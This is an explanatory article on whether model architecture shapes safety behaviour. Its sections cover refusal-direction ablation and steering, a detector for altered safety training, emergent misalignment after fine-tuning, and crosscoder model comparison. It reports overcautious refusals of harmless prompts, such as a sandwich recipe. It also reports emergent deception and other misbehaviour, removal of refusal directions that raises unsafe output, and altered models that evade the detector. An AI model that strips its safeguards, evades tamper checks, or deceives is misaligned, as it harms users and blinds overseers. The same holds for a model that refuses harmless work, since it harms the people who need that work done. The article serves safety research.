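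Merrill and colleagues also put the hybrid model through Olmo 3's post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their main comparisons of the two models cover general knowledge, maths, code and long texts.

Safety scores are available for Olmo 3, the transformer in the pair. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often twelve versions of the model gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks. The Instruct versions answer directly, while the Think versions reason at length first.

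| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

All five versions have the same architecture, yet the unsafe rate on AILuminate varies threefold even among the four post-trained versions. A comparison with Olmo Hybrid would have to use versions from the same training stage, or readers could mistake an effect of post-training for one of architecture.

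Broader surveys have the same difficulty separating the effects of architecture and training. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on four safety benchmarks. Llama models produced less unsafe output but refused more harmless prompts, while Qwen and DeepSeek models did the reverse. These tendencies were stable within each family across sizes and generations, which Al Hasan and Biswas interpret as evidence that post-training matters more than architecture. Stability alone can't show this, because models in one family tend to share both architecture and post-training. However, Llama 3 and Qwen3 are similar transformers that both use SwiGLU, so differences in training more likely explain the contrast between them.

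Studies have found some differences between transformers and recurrent designs. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) found that models of every architecture tested make up false information, but in situations that can differ a good deal between architectures. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) compared a state-space model with a transformer of the same size trained on the same text, and found that some inputs make the state-space model lose earlier information in a way the transformer does not. A benchmark of short harmful requests would probably not reveal this kind of weakness.

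### The refusal direction in four architectures

Developers can also look for safety-related structure inside a model. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Earlier work found that refusal depends largely on one direction in this space. To estimate it, researchers average the model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtract:

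$$u = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $u$ to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing the component along $u$ makes it more likely to comply.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether models without ordinary attention have the same refusal direction. It compared transformers (mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) with a state-space model (Falcon-Mamba), a recurrent model (RWKV-6) and a hybrid (Zamba2).

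The raw numbers aren't comparable, because each model has its own coordinates. If harmful and harmless prompts differ by (3, 0) in one model and by (0, 3) in another, the two directions look unrelated, although a quarter turn maps one onto the other. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran the same prompts through two models and found the rotation $R$ that best matched their activations $a_i$ and $b_i$:

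$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\; \sum_i \lVert R a_i - b_i \rVert^2.$$

A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it can align the two sets of activations only if they already have a similar shape. A more flexible map could construct the second model's refusal direction even if the first model had nothing like it.

A linear probe trained to recognise harmful prompts in Llama also worked in Falcon-Mamba after this rotation. On pairs of prompts with similar wording, it had an AUC of 1.00, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. In a harder test that left out a whole category of harm, the two probes scored 0.75 and 0.78. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts lowered the AUC to 0.33.

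They then removed Llama's rotated refusal direction from the other models and measured how often those models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model and place | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mixing output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
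| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The effect is clear in Falcon-Mamba and in Zamba2's state-space layers. It is weaker in RWKV-6, where removing a random direction also did a lot of damage. The results for Zamba2's attention layers are inconclusive.

The architectures differed in where researchers had to estimate the direction. They had to use the attention output in a transformer and the state-space block's output in Falcon-Mamba, in each case before the model added that output to the residual stream. Amplifying a direction estimated from the residual stream itself usually led to broken text. Where they added a given direction hardly mattered. In Falcon-Mamba, a direction estimated at the block output reduced the success rate of one jailbreak to 6% whether they added it there or in the residual stream. A safety tool that estimates the direction from the wrong place could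 therefore fail on a new architecture even if the model has the structure the tool needs.

Bosco and Srinivasan also built a defence that amplifies the refusal direction whenever a probe flags a prompt as harmful. It cut the jailbreak's success rate from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba, but only from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6. Amplifying the direction for every prompt worked equally well on Falcon-Mamba but made it refuse 86% of harmless prompts that sounded suspicious, compared with 12% when only flagged prompts triggered the amplification.

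The defence was no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the two methods refused 46.3% and 47.5%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than that steering it improves safety. Transferring the direction between models helped when labelled examples were scarce. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a direction transferred from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from the same few labels in Falcon-Mamba alone.

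These released models were all trained on different data, so the study can't separate the effects of architecture and data on how they represent refusal. Two models that share a refusal direction may also refuse different requests, since different prompts can activate it in each model.

### A check for altered safety training

Internal structure could also show whether a model's safety training is still intact. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a tool that compares activations on 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It projects the activations onto the direction between the two groups and measures the separation

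$$\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s},$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. A score above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 suggests that safety training is missing.

Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, all of them transformers, and measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests.

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
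|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same, refusal direction removed | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same, refusal direction altered | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.45 | 97% |

The altered Gemma model passed the tool's check although it complied with every request, and a small architectural detail seems to be involved. According to the person who altered the model, the usual method of removing the refusal direction worked less well on Gemma 2 because it normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The method used instead left harmful and harmless prompts well separated but rotated the direction between them.

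To catch such cases, the tool's second stage compares the model with a clean copy of itself. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. In some layers of the altered Gemma model, the similarity fell to 0.70. But in the layer the tool would normally choose, it was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so detection depended on checking other layers.

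Both stages failed on DarkIdol, which answered nearly every harmful request even though its separation and direction remained largely intact. The change may lie in how the model turns its internal activity into words, though nobody has published its training procedure. Worryingly, a normal-looking internal structure doesn't guarantee normal behaviour in new architectures either.

Messenger set the thresholds using 13 of the 14 models and tested the tool on the one left out, repeating this for each model. The tool classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). The scores are also imprecise, with 95% intervals typically 3.4 units wide. The second stage can detect tampering with a known model, but a newly designed model has no earlier clean copy to serve as a baseline, so this stage can't be used to determine whether a new activation function changed what safety training achieved.

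### Emergent misalignment across model families

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned to write insecure code, began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" both fit the fine-tuning data, so which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias. If architectures differ in how often they learn the broader rule, that difference would matter for safety.

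Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

so a rise from 60% to 77% scores 0.425. A score of 1 would mean that the model always misbehaves after fine-tuning.

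| Model | Average over all behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed, is also the only model that Domingues and colleagues describe as a hybrid with state-space layers. They suggest that the fine-tuning may have had less influence on this model, so the result does not necessarily mean that the architecture resists emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to selected parts of the network. In this model, the additions reached the feed-forward part of all 64 layers but the attention part of only 16. The other 48 layers mix information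 between positions with state-space components, which LoRA left untouched.

Some evidence suggests that hybrids are not generally immune to emergent misalignment. The six models fine-tuned on harmful data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) include Qwen3.5-27B, which Merrill and colleagues list as a hybrid. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset tested, misalignment varied strongly and predictably from prompt to prompt, which would be hard to observe in a model that never became misaligned.

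The prediction used each model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning. Prompts whose activations were closer to the average for the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers afterwards (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that earlier activations could account for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. This makes pretraining data a serious confounder. Pretraining largely determines which prompts a model represents as similar, so two model families could generalise differently from the same fine-tuning data even if their architectures were identical.

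Direct tests of how pretraining data affects misalignment have given mixed results. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining data showed the misaligned version of a task. This affected how widely misalignment spread when the task was hard to learn. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took four language models pretrained on different data mixtures and fine-tuned them on three harmful datasets. All four became misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. The size of the confounding effect from pretraining data is therefore uncertain and may depend on the task.

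Superficial features of the fine-tuning data matter as well. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping its content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the datasets differed in response length. Domingues and colleagues used the same datasets for every model, which removes one source of variation, but they fine-tuned each model only once per dataset. Their table shows that models differ greatly in susceptibility, but it does not establish that architecture is the reason.

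### Looking for differences without a prepared test

People design safety tests around what they think might go wrong, but a crosscoder can suggest differences between models that nobody thought to test for. It takes two models' activations on the same text and learns a dictionary of features, each a direction in the activations of one or both models. Only a few features may be active at a time, and together they must reproduce both sets of activations. These constraints tend to produce features that people can interpret, such as a topic or a style.

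Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, noticed that ordinary crosscoders favour features shared by both models, because such features help to reproduce two sets of activations at once. They divided the dictionary into shared features, features only for model A and features only for model B. Leaving out a small extra term, training minimises

$$\lVert x_A - \hat x_A \rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - \hat x_B \rVert^2,$$

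where $\hat x_A$ may use only shared and A-only features, and $\hat x_B$ only shared and B-only ones. To check what an exclusive feature does, they amplified or suppressed it and compared the model's answers.

In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, one Qwen feature controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. Earlier work had led the experimenters to expect such differences. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model revealed an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

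Most features that the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so people still have to check the candidates. Some useful features also appeared in only some training runs. All four models are transformers, and their different training data is a more likely source of political views than their architectural differences. The crosscoder can be used without a list of suspected faults, but it was trained on ordinary web text and chats, so it could easily miss a feature that is active only on other kinds of input.

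### A decisive experiment

A good experiment would first need a measure of how much safety behaviour varies between models with the same architecture. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using transformers with a billion weights. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, changing only the seed between the three. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each of these to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For pairs of models, they calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates across prompts.

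| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the post-training seed | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the pretraining data | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed alone had almost as much effect on which jailbreaks worked as changing both the seed and the data. The data had more influence on how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for 49% of the variation between models. If Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid failed on different prompts, that alone would be weak evidence that architecture was the cause, because two training runs of Olmo 3 would probably differ too.

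To isolate the effect of the activation function, an experimenter could pretrain five models with SwiGLU and five with squared ReLU, using the same data and number of weights and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They would then test whether models with different activation functions behave less alike than models with the same one. Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so if the activation function had no effect, the true grouping would show the largest contrast with a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.8%. With three models per design there are only ten groupings, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance 10% of the time. Extra post-training seeds can't make up for having too few pretraining runs, since copies of one pretraining run behave almost identically.

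One design may learn faster, so the experimenter should compare the models both after training on the same number of tokens and at the same validation loss. The experimenter would then give all of them identical post-training and run the standard safety tests on them.

Next, the experimenter would run the out-of-range tests, chosen before seeing any results. One test could use a deliberate gap in the safety training. For example, every harmful request in the training data could be in English, and every request in another language could be harmless. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" would then fit the data equally well, so a harmful request in French would test which rule the model follows, as the red square does. Other tests could use conversations much longer than any in training, or fine-tune the models on a narrow harmful dataset and measure how far the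 harmful behaviour spreads. The fine-tuning test should update all the weights, to avoid the problem with LoRA, and compare models at equal training loss, because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grows as training loss falls.

Researchers could use a crosscoder to look for differences that these tests miss. They would need a baseline from two models that differ only in their seed, since some features will look exclusive to one model even in that pair.

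If the two groups scored alike on the standard tests but differed reliably on the other tests, standard evaluations would have missed an effect of the activation function. If they scored alike on both, the choice of activation function would probably matter little for safety at that size, at least for the behaviours tested. Repeating the experiment with recurrent layers in place of attention would test the effect of architecture. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect of the seed in models of 150 and 300 million weights, so a first version could need fairly little compute. The experiment would still need repeating with larger models, because the ranking of two designs can reverse with scale, as it did for SwiGLU and MemGLU.
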